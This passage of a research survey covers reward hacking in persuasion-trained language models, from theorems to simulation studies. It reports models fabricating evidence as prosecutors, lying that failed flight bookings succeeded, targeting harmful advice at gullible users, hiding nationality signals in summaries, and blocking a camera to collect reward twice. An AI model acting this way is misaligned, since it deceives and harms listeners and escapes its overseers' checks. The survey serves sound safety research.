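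Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the expected proxy reward J but lowers the true one:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

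This is very hard to avoid. Suppose a chatbot can talk to smokers in three ways, and ranking them by belief shift gives the right order.

| Approach | Belief shift | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 10 | 10 |
| Brief advice | 3 | 6 |
| Lecture | 0 | 0 |

If the chatbot must always use one approach, this proxy is unhackable. But language models choose their words partly at random. A chatbot that flips a coin between open questions and lecturing has an average belief shift of 5 and an average benefit of 5. It scores higher on the proxy than a chatbot that always gives brief advice, but does less good.

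Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a system can use any random mixture of actions, and neither reward is constant, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. This holds even if we consider only near-optimal policies. With a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not just a copy of the true reward. This gives a developer some reason to limit a health coach to a fixed set of approved messages, although it doesn't show that any particular proxy is safe.

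The theorem means that belief shift is almost certainly hackable as a proxy for the listener's good, even when combined with an imperfect ethics score. It doesn't mean that training will lead a model to exploit this. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts harmless mistakes. For example, a reward for washing dishes gives no credit for solving climate change, but a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to find a solution.

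Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking less strictly in *Correlated Proxies*, a comparison that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also makes. They start from a base policy, such as the model before this round of training. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters, and hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. They prove that a penalty for straying from the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. Their theory favours a penalty that compares the situations each policy reaches as well as the words it chooses.

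In ordinary counselling, where most counsellors are honest, smokers who become readier to quit may well be better off. Belief shift would then be a reasonable proxy for benefit when an AI's behaviour stays close to ordinary counselling, and a worse one as it moves further away. In sales or politics, belief shift may not correlate with benefit to start with, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

### A weighted sum or a constraint

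There are two obvious ways to add an ethical score to a reward. Let b be the belief shift in a conversation and q an ethical score from 0 to 1, where 1 means no violation. A weighted sum subtracts a penalty, with a weight λ that the developer chooses:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,b - \lambda(1-q)\,\right]$$

A constraint sets a minimum score and maximises belief shift among the policies that meet it:

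$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[\,b\,] \quad \text{subject to } q \ge q_{\min} \text{ in every conversation}$$

Under the weighted sum, a manipulative message beats an honest one whenever

$$b_{\text{manipulative}} - b_{\text{honest}} > \lambda\,(q_{\text{honest}} - q_{\text{manipulative}})$$

Suppose an honest message has a belief shift of 3 and a perfect ethical score, while a manipulative one has a belief shift of 5 and an ethical score of 0.4. With λ = 5, the honest message gets a reward of 3 and the manipulative one gets 5 − 3 = 2, so the penalty works. But it fails for the people on whom manipulation works best. If the manipulative message shifts a frightened listener's belief by 8, it gets a reward of 8 − 3 = 5, which is more than the honest message gets.

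Since the readiness scale stops at 10, raising the weight above about 17 would keep the persuader from gaining by sending this manipulative message to any listener. But such a weight makes the persuader very sensitive to errors in the ethical score. If a classifier wrongly gave an honest message a score of 0.9, the message would lose 1.7 points, more than half of its belief shift.

With a constraint of q ≥ 0.9, the manipulative message is out of bounds however well it works. It matters, though, that the constraint applies to every conversation. If the developer requires only an average of 0.9, the persuader can use the manipulative message in one conversation in six, because

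$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 0.4 = 0.9$$

The system would gain the most reward by using that allowance on the listeners who are easiest to frighten. A constraint on the average is close to a weighted sum, since it amounts to choosing the weight at which the allowance runs out.

A constraint amounts to an absolute ban on manipulation, so it gives the wrong answer in the earlier case of the friend and the abusive partner. It also doesn't reward the persuader for doing better than the minimum. Above all, the ethical score is itself a proxy, so if the classifier misses a selective statistic, the constraint will always allow it. Skalse and colleagues suggest constrained training as a possible alternative to pure reward optimisation, but Laidlaw and colleagues object that it only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights.

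### When the listener's preferences change

The results so far assume that the true reward is fixed and that the persuader optimises a poor proxy for it. But persuasion can also change what the listener wants, and so how she would score the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person a different reward function for each "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

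In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would initially rate being shown them at −100, but once converted, he would rate each further showing at +100. Suppose that doing nothing is always worth 0 and the system acts three times.

| Who does the scoring | Do nothing | Show conspiracies every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before the change | 0 | −300 |
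| Bob after the change | 0 | +300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 0 | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |

The earlier and later Bob disagree about which outcome is better, and the mathematics doesn't determine who is right. Most people would side with the earlier Bob, but Carroll and colleagues note that the influence can look desirable when the same numbers describe a different situation. For instance, a smoker might hate the first conversation about quitting and be grateful for all the later ones. The previous section's test of endorsement also can't determine whether the earlier or later judgment is right.

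Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose ranking counts.

| Rule | Result for Bob over three steps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| *Real-time:* the current self scores each step | Converts him | Early costs are worth paying to create a self that is easier to please |
| *Final:* the last self scores everything | Converts him, even in one step | Ignores every objection he had before the change |
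| *Initial:* the first self scores everything | Leaves him alone | Locks in whatever he wanted at the start |
| *Natural shifts:* the selves he would have had without the AI do the scoring | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him improve on that path, and can still push him off it |
| *Constrained real-time:* the current self scores, but his preferences must develop as they would have without the AI | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |
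| *Myopic:* the current self scores only the immediate step | Leaves him alone | Allows influence that pays off at once, and limits what the system can do |
| *Privileged:* one chosen self scores everything | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still move him away from that self |
| *Unanimous:* every possible self must rate the policy at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |

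Scoring by the initial self, which looks like the safest rule, will keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he is already one when the system first learns his preferences. If he drifts away from those beliefs by chance, the system will bring him back. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns Charlie's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would go on encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

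This rule can even push people away from their initial selves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a character named Derek wants above all to become a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who hates being one, then keeps him writing poetry because his former self would have approved.

The unanimous rule allows some influence. A tutor could change a student's interests if the student would welcome the change both before and after. Among the policies that pass, the rule picks one that can't be made better for one of the person's selves, earlier or later, without becoming worse for another. But any one self can block a policy, so a smoker who dreads quitting could veto help she would later be glad of.

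Existing training methods already make this choice, usually implicitly. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks resemble the real-time rule, because people click on what they want at that moment. Ordinary training on human feedback can resemble the final rule, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have affected their judgement. A reward for belief shift is different because it scores the change itself and ignores what the person thinks of that change before, during or after it.

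### How a longer horizon can strengthen the incentive

A system has an influence incentive when changing the person who scores it would lead that person to score it higher. Under Carroll and colleagues' slightly broader formal test, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have without the system.

Under the real-time rule, converting Bob costs 100 once and earns 100 at every later step. Over a horizon of H steps, the total is

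$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

With a horizon of one step, the system loses 100 by converting Bob. With two steps it breaks even, with three it gains 100, and with ten it gains 800. Discounting future rewards may not remove the incentive. With the smoking coach's discount factor of 0.85 per session and no end date, the future rewards from converting Bob would be worth about 567 at the start, compared with an initial loss of 100.

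Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could before, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. A longer horizon also gives the system time for influence that takes many steps, such as slowly building someone's trust before exploiting it.

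But a longer horizon can also weaken the incentive, so no single horizon is safe for every kind of influence. Clickbait increases clicks at first but later makes users distrust the recommendations. A system that optimizes only for the next step will use it, while one that optimizes over a longer horizon may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. The same would be true of a chatbot whose false alarm made the smoker stop trusting it within a month.

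These results matter for any attempt to reward long-term impact. If a developer asks people a year later how satisfied they are with a chatbot's influence, the chatbot has had a year to change the people giving the score. Testing whether a smoker still smokes is safer in this respect, because the result doesn't depend on her opinion of the chatbot.

Long relationships create another problem, even if the listener's preferences stay the same. In an example by Gan and colleagues, a persuader repeatedly gives a listener useful tips, but earns most when the listener makes a certain move that ends the exchange. If the persuader shares everything it knows, a short-sighted listener still makes the move, and the persuader's total payoff is 6. A far-sighted listener stays for more tips, and the payoff falls to 4/3. The persuader can then do better by making its advice worse. It gives the right tip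 on purpose only 10% of the time and a random one otherwise, so the listener no longer gains by staying. It does better still by threatening to stop sharing information unless the listener obeys. A chatbot that people consult every day could learn similar tactics from a long-term reward.

### Three proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to penalise the system for shifting people's preferences away from where they would have gone without it. Developers have tried penalties in training, but a single penalty can be too small over a long horizon. If converting Bob incurs one penalty of 500, the gain of 100(H − 2) exceeds it once the horizon H reaches eight steps. To prevent this, the penalty would have to recur at every step or grow with the horizon. No gain in reward can outweigh a constraint, but a constraint may leave the system with nothing to do, as the constrained real-time rule shows.

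Both versions also need a baseline, which is an estimate of how Bob's preferences would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is hard to estimate in practice. Persuasion adds another difficulty because changing the user's preferences may be the purpose of the system. A smoker who signs up for help wants the chatbot to alter her feelings about cigarettes, and a penalty on every shift in preferences would discourage that help along with manipulation.

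Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive without penalising the change. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. Their examples include users' preferences and a person's political beliefs. During training, the developer works out the reward as though the delicate part had stayed on the course it would have taken under some default action:

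$$\text{reward for action } a = U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

Here, U is the total reward, Z is the delicate part, and ā is the default action. In Bob's case, the system would get no credit for clicks that resulted from converting him, because the calculation would use the reactions he would have had if he had never been converted. Showing him conspiracies three times would earn −300. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control the delicate part.

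An agent trained on a path-specific objective may still accidentally change the delicate part of its environment, such as a user's beliefs. The method is therefore safe only if that part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. "Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" suggests that political beliefs might be relatively stable, since most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions. That is less reassuring when someone talks alone with one chatbot for hours. The objective is also difficult to calculate, because beyond a single step, experiments generally can't show what the reward would have been without the effects that pass through the delicate part. The developer therefore needs a causal model of how people change.

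Persuasion complicates this because the belief the system is supposed to change can't also be treated as delicate. If the calculation held the smoker's readiness to quit at its default value, every message would earn the same reward. The developer has to divide the smoker's mind into parts, perhaps treating her readiness as the target and her trust in the chatbot and her standards for judging it as delicate. For a political persuader, the target and the delicate part are the same belief, so removing the incentive to control it would also remove the reward.

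Another remedy shortens the horizon used in training but asks someone else to look ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary system chooses an action for its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. A MONA system is trained only on

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r_{\text{immediate}} + r_{\text{approval}}$$

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to.

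Suppose a chatbot asks a smoker about her children, and ten minutes later describes them at her funeral. If the second message makes her much readier to quit, ordinary training also reinforces the innocent-looking question that set it up. MONA rewards the question only if a clinician thinks asking it was a good idea. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that a MONA system has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones.

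They tested the idea in three settings, none of which involved persuasion. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that its poor programs could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality ones. In the second, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them from the summary alone. The data were constructed so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't use nationality. In the third, a simple grid world, a system with a long horizon learned to block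 a camera so that it could collect a reward twice, and a fully short-sighted one did not.

In the loan experiment, the researchers also tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the decision-maker read the summary, and the hidden signals came back. A developer who scores each persuasive message by letting a simulated listener finish the conversation would be making much the same mistake, because approval would again depend on whether the influence worked.

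Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that MONA also can't fix undesired behaviour that takes only one step, such as telling users what they like to hear. The false claim about brain damage fits into a single message. The system also still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval, and a persuader is likely to be good at that. If the listener gives the approval, MONA doesn't protect her from the message she is rating. A separate overseer would be better placed, but would still have to recognise a selective statistic or an unfair appeal to fear.

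## Simulation experiments on rewarding belief change

The theorems show that a persuader can shift a listener's beliefs further by leaving the listener worse off. A model in training learns to do so only if it happens to try a harmful tactic and is rewarded for it. Researchers have tested how often this happens by training language models to persuade other language models. The most detailed test is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, in which Wei, Desai and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and Princeton, trained models to act as prosecutors.

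### The Old Bailey trials

The cases come from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each one has a short description of the charge and a fixed list of evidence, which the prosecutor can see and the juror can't. The fixed list makes lies much easier to spot than in an open debate, because the prosecutor must have made up any witness or document it mentions that appears in neither the list nor the description. Wei and colleagues used 1,121 trials for training and kept 100 for testing.

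The prosecutors were mainly two small Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, and the juror was a larger Qwen model. The prosecutor sent the juror three messages, and after each one the juror gave a probability of guilt. A neutral juror started at 0.5. A "stubborn" juror started at 0.1 and was instructed to update reluctantly and to discount vague or merely rhetorical arguments. Both kinds of juror assumed that the prosecutor might hold evidence back but that whatever it revealed "is always true".

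The reward was

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

where μ₀ is the juror's belief in guilt at the start, μ₃ is the belief after the third message, and r_f is a score for writing in the required format. Training ran for 100 steps of GRPO, the method that compares each attempt with others at the same task. The prompt asked the prosecutor to be honest, but honesty had no effect on the reward. Nor did the truth about the defendant, so a wrongful conviction earned as much as a rightful one.

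Wei and colleagues had a language model check each conversation for 42 strategies the prosecutor might have used to persuade the juror. They classed 31 as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. Four of the misaligned strategies distort the facts: false information, misrepresentation of real evidence, false promises and rumours. The other seven are coercive and include threats, impersonating an authority, misstating the burden of proof and "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what to believe or decide.

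Other people would classify some tactics differently. The list of acceptable tactics includes time pressure and appeals to fear and guilt, some of which El-Sayed and colleagues would call manipulative. It also includes leaving out evidence that helps the defendant. But the auditor treats "I urge you to update your belief" as coercive, although lawyers often say similar things in court.

### More belief, more inventions

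Training greatly increased belief shift, the measure it used. With the stubborn juror, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. This juror started out 10% sure of guilt, so after a shift of 0.86 it was 96% sure on average.

Over the same 100 steps, the number of claims the prosecutors fabricated rose from about one per trial to more than six. The number of different misaligned strategies per trial grew by only a little over 25%.

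In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained 4B model, acting as prosecutor, drew mostly on the real evidence in its first message, including a constable's discovery of the clothes under a bed. The stubborn juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and complained that there was no eyewitness and no confession. In its next message, the model presented a handwritten note reading "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also presented surveillance video from the pub, although every trial in the collection took place in 1913 or earlier.

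Misconduct grew most with the less receptive juror. By the end of training, 73% of trials with the neutral juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with nearly all trials with the stubborn one, probably for two reasons. The stubborn juror's belief had further to rise, so a convincing lie could bring a larger reward. It was also instructed to hold out for specific, well-supported proof, which the prosecutor could only invent when the file contained none. The reward for belief shift therefore gave prosecutors a reason to push harder against resistance, whereas MIBot's clinicians wanted their chatbot to slow down with a reluctant smoker.

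Wei and colleagues also tested the prosecutors in two roles that were not part of the training: an estate agent persuading a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a tired patient. In both roles, the trained models made up substantially more claims than the untrained ones.

### Why lying paid

Wei and colleagues examined which strategies correlated with large belief shifts in 8,800 conversations. They first subtracted the average effect of each trial, and of each combination of model and prompt, because some trials have stronger evidence and some prompts produce better prosecutors, which would make a simple correlation misleading.

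Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with belief shift, and training had increased them the most. But some acceptable strategies, including logical argument, were also associated with large shifts. As with the smoking chatbot's open questions and false alarm, the reward did not distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable strategies, so training could reinforce whichever kind the model found first or could produce more easily. For a small model with little evidence to work with, inventing a confession may be easier than building a good argument.

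These are correlations, so they don't prove that the lies caused the shifts. A prosecutor that invents evidence may also write more confidently. Still, the jurors were told that all revealed evidence was reliable, which is a good reason to think the lies themselves mattered.

It is less clear that the models' false claims were deliberate. Wei and colleagues extracted fabricated claims from the conversations and asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising the fabrications, even though these became easier to recognise. They also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked the question on its own. Some of the fabrications were therefore probably failures to keep track of the evidence, though they still misinformed the juror.

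### What the remedies achieved

The simplest remedy was guidance. Wei and colleagues put definitions of all 42 strategies in the prompt and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. They also tried clean demonstrations, which meant first training the model to imitate 614 conversations in which the auditor had found no violations. Either the model itself or a stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini, had written these conversations. Finally, they subtracted a penalty of 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that the auditor found:

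$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3 \times (\text{number of misaligned strategies used})$$

| Remedy | When measured | Change in misaligned strategies, 4B | Change, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Before reward training | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own demonstrations | Before reward training | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | Before reward training | −45.1% | −16.4% |
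| Guidance and penalty | After 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and penalty | After 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

The improvements in the first three rows didn't last once Wei and colleagues trained these models on belief shift alone. The models quickly went back to misaligned strategies, although the ones that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better behaved. In one trial, a model with the full guidance wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, but in the same passage it planned to present a letter that wasn't in the evidence. It then presented the letter.

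The penalty had a lasting effect because it changed what training rewarded, but it considerably reduced the gain in persuasiveness. With guidance and the penalty, belief shift rose by only 27.3% for the 4B model and 26.0% for the 8B model, compared with about 76% and 132% after training on belief shift alone. The comparison is rough because the models trained on belief shift alone had no guidance in their prompts. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations raised the gains to 31.0% and 48.5%. This combination gave the best trade-off, similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 themselves. The model's own demonstrations added little, perhaps because they contained no honest technique that it didn't already have.

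In the trial over the stolen clothes, the 4B model with the full combination of remedies relied on the constable's testimony and the defendants' false denials. The stubborn juror's belief still reached 0.82 after two messages. Wei and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the improvement, so it may not be typical, but it shows that the invented confession wasn't necessary.

During reward training, the models also practised judging whether statements about a case were true, so that they would learn to recognise fabrications. They became almost perfect at it but used misaligned strategies about as often as before. Being able to tell true from false gives a model no reason to prefer the truth if lies earn more reward. The penalty, by contrast, reduced misconduct without making the models much better at spotting fabrications.

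### How large a penalty needs to be

Suppose one conversation has a belief shift of 0.86 and uses three misaligned strategies, while a clean one has a shift of 0.60. Both are in the right format, so that part of the reward cancels out. Without a penalty, training favours the dishonest conversation. With a penalty of λ per violation, the clean conversation wins if

$$0.86 - 3\lambda < 0.60 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda > \frac{0.26}{3} \approx 0.087$$

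A penalty of 0.3 is more than three times what is needed, which leaves room for an imperfect auditor. If the auditor catches a share d of violations and never accuses an honest prosecutor, the clean conversation wins on average when

$$0.86 - 3(0.3)d < 0.60 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d > \frac{0.26}{0.9} \approx 29\%$$

This seems easy to achieve only when there are three violations. The penalty counts each strategy once, however often the prosecutor uses it. A prosecutor that gives up threats and coercion but invents six pieces of evidence has committed only one violation, and the auditor would have to catch it about 87% of the time (0.26 ÷ 0.3). This may help explain why the penalty reduced coercive strategies more than distortive ones. The auditor already lists each fabricated claim, so a developer could penalize each one.

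As in the smoking example, a fixed penalty deters violations least when honest persuasion isn't working. If the real evidence is so weak that a conversation without violations shifts the juror by only 0.30, committing one violation to achieve a shift of 0.86 yields a higher reward, even if the auditor catches every violation. The defendant is presumably also most likely to be innocent when the evidence is weak. Wei and colleagues define their aim as maximising persuasion above a minimum standard of alignment, but they train with a weighted sum instead of a constraint.

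If the auditor wrongly flags the clean conversation once, that conversation's reward falls from 0.60 to 0.30. The dishonest conversation would then score higher if the auditor caught only one of its three violations, because its reward would be 0.56.

### One model as juror and auditor

The same Qwen model played the juror, detected violations during training and measured how many remained afterwards. A distortion it fails to detect can convince the juror without being penalised or counted in the results. Training would favour such distortions, so the true reductions in violations may be smaller than the reported ones.

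Wei and colleagues checked the auditor against human judgment by having doctoral students in computer science review its verdicts on 30 conversations. The students agreed with 95% of the verdicts, but they may have agreed more readily because they saw the verdicts first. None of the 30 conversations came from models trained on belief shift alone, which fabricated the most evidence. Wei and colleagues also replaced the juror with a DeepSeek model and found a similar trade-off, so the results don't depend on one particular juror. A similar test with a different auditor would be just as useful.

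The prosecutors were also small models, and the 14B one behaved much like the 4B and 8B ones. The strongest current models are far more capable, so they might find good honest arguments more often, or tell lies that an auditor can't catch. Size alone doesn't seem to prevent misconduct. Wei and colleagues point to Vending-Bench 2, a simulated business in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics on suppliers to get better prices.

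Finally, the juror was a language model, and simulated listeners may not respond as people do. This juror also heard no defence lawyer and could not check claims, whereas a real juror would probably have asked about the surveillance video.

### Rewards for sales, votes and likes

The effects were smaller and less consistent when models competed for an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8B models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character chose between two versions of each message, and the model learned to imitate the version that most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the characters' comments. El and Zou prompted the models to stick to the facts, as in the Old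 Bailey study.

In their abstract, El and Zou report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation. These pairs mix results from different training methods and, for the elections, from different models. The next table includes only results from one method, text feedback, and shows the gain over a 50% win rate against the untrained model.

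| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Type of misconduct | Share of messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts, though more than 95% of them still contained none, and it fell in Llama's. "Disinformation" here means any number that wasn't in the source material, so it includes a made-up death toll but would also include a correct figure from elsewhere. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and other demographic details instead of biographies, populist language and misrepresentation still increased. On average, election disinformation didn't change and encouragement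 of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The difference from the Old Bailey results could have several causes. El and Zou trained their models by imitation for a single pass through the data, whereas Wei and colleagues ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The stubborn juror also demanded proof, which a shopper choosing between two product descriptions doesn't do. Neither study varied these features separately, so we can't tell which mattered most.

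El and Zou tested one result on people. In 925 choices, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, close to the advantage in the simulation. Because only 38 people made these choices, the evidence is weaker than 925 choices by different people would be. Still, it shows that persuasive skill learned from simulated shoppers can carry over to real people, at least for written product descriptions.

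Text feedback won over the audience slightly more often than plain imitation, but El and Zou found that the two methods had similar effects on misconduct on average. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes even more detailed feedback that rewards each turn based on what the simulated listener believes at that point. This produced much better persuaders than rewarding only the outcome, but it would still reward a lie that worked.

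### Rewards for approval

A chatbot rewarded for user approval can earn that reward without changing anyone's beliefs. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all the test settings. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and to agree with extreme political views. When a flight booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

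One setting produced an influence incentive like the one in Bob's case. The simulated user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave the chatbot higher ratings for the rest of the conversation, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues admit this set-up is unrealistic but argue that a chatbot could learn to do the same only with users on whom it works.

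They tested such targeting in simulated therapy conversations. In one version, only 2% of users would reward harmful advice, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give harmful advice to these users and sensible advice to everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. The Old Bailey study couldn't have revealed this behaviour, because it used only two types of juror and trained against each separately. An auditor would have to compare how a persuader treats different kinds of people, because a low average rate of violations wouldn't rule out targeting.

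Williams and colleagues also tested remedies, with less success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data helped little. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked in some settings, but in the flight-booking task the chatbot switched from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of their trips. A penalty for lying would have encouraged the same switch unless the auditor also checked for the new tactic.

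In exploratory runs, models trained on conversations of up to ten turns behaved no worse than models trained on one or two turns. The longer training was too unstable for the models to learn much, so this result doesn't contradict the theory that longer horizons can strengthen incentives to influence users.

### Rewards for accurate beliefs

The Old Bailey auditor looked for forbidden tactics. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, instead measured what the listener ended up believing. They call their measure belief misalignment:

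$$R = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

Here φ records whether each fact is true (1) or false (0), b₀ and bₙ are the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, and n is the number of messages from the persuader. The double bars denote the sum of the errors across all the facts. The score is positive if the listener ends up further from the truth.

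For example, suppose a house is big and has a backyard and a basement, but it has no garage and isn't quiet. A buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 about each feature, for a total error of 2.5, and believes whatever the seller says. The seller could take any of three approaches, each using five messages:

| What the seller says | Remaining error | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| The truth about all five features | 0 | −0.5 |
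| Only the three good features | 1 | −0.3 |
| The three good features, plus a garage and a quiet street | 2 | −0.1 |

The seller who doesn't mention the noise scores worse than the one who does, so a reward based on this measure can discourage selective truths. The Old Bailey penalty can't do this because leaving out evidence isn't one of its 11 violations. But even the lying seller has a negative score, because three truths outweigh two lies, so a developer who checked only that buyers were better informed overall would miss the lies.

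Abdulhai and colleagues compared the measure with people's ratings of 60 conversations. It correlated with the ratings at 0.79, higher than any of four alternatives, including counting false statements (0.61). One alternative, which measured how much the listener's beliefs changed regardless of direction, correlated at 0.74, but it would penalise an honest seller for being informative.

They then used belief misalignment to train a Llama model with 8 billion weights in the house-viewing task. Its deception score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard version. They report no significant sacrifice in task performance, but the task score fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations gave a deception score of 0.25 and barely lowered the task score, to 0.52. A much larger Llama model that was told to be truthful had the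 worst deception score in the comparison, 0.75.

The result for filtered conversations looks better than the Old Bailey result for clean demonstrations, but Wei and colleagues then trained their models on belief shift, which undid most of the benefit, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues stopped after fine-tuning. Good examples may be enough if the developer doesn't then reward persuasion. When Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model for task success alone, its deception barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.44, but its task score fell. Because the training didn't make the model a better seller, this is weak evidence that rewarding success is harmless.

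Measuring belief misalignment requires a complete list of relevant facts whose truth the developer knows. This works for facts such as whether a house has a garage, but nobody could write such a list for most political arguments. Even for the nicotine patch, the developer would have to list the results of all the trials. If the list contained only the best trial, the selective statistic would get a perfect score. The measure also doesn't capture pressure that leaves factual beliefs unchanged, such as making a smoker feel guilty.

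## Simulation experiments on rewards drawn from the listener

A smoker can feel guilty or cornered even when her beliefs about cigarettes are accurate. To account for those feelings, a reward needs information beyond which facts she accepts, such as her worries, her personality, or whether she is becoming more open to quitting. Researchers have built several such rewards but have tested them mostly on simulated listeners.

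### Adding up good qualities

Early reward functions scored the persuader's replies for qualities that people tend to like. In 2022, Samad and colleagues' charity fundraising system and a similar one by Mishra and colleagues added up scores for qualities such as empathy, politeness, coherence and avoiding repetition. These scores measure the reply rather than the listener's reaction, so a persuader can score well with a kind, fluent message that the listener dislikes.

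*PersuaRL*, the system for selling motor insurance, adds scores that depend on the customer's latest message. Four small models separately identify the customer's intent, the customer's mood, the important insurance terms in the conversation, and a suitable persuasion strategy, such as a logical or emotional appeal. A selector decides which of these to use, and another model writes the reply. GRPO trains the selector by comparing eight choices at each turn on a weighted sum of five rewards.

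| Reward | What raises it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The reply resembles others that use a strategy suited to the customer's message | 0.15 |
| Intent | The reply resembles messages with the same intent as the customer's | 0.15 |
| Context | The reply is close in meaning to the conversation, with the latest message counting double | 0.20 |
| Non-repetition | The reply shares few words with the previous one | 0.15 |
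| Judge | An AI judge finds the reply persuasive and engaging | 0.35 |

For example, if two consecutive replies use 40 different words between them and have 10 in common, the non-repetition score is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75.

The team chose the weights by how well the resulting model predicted held-out dialogues, not by considering what matters in selling insurance. The winning weights scored 3.91723 on this measure, where lower is better. The runner-up scored almost the same, 3.91726, although it gave the judge a weight of only 0.2. The test didn't measure which balance is better for customers.

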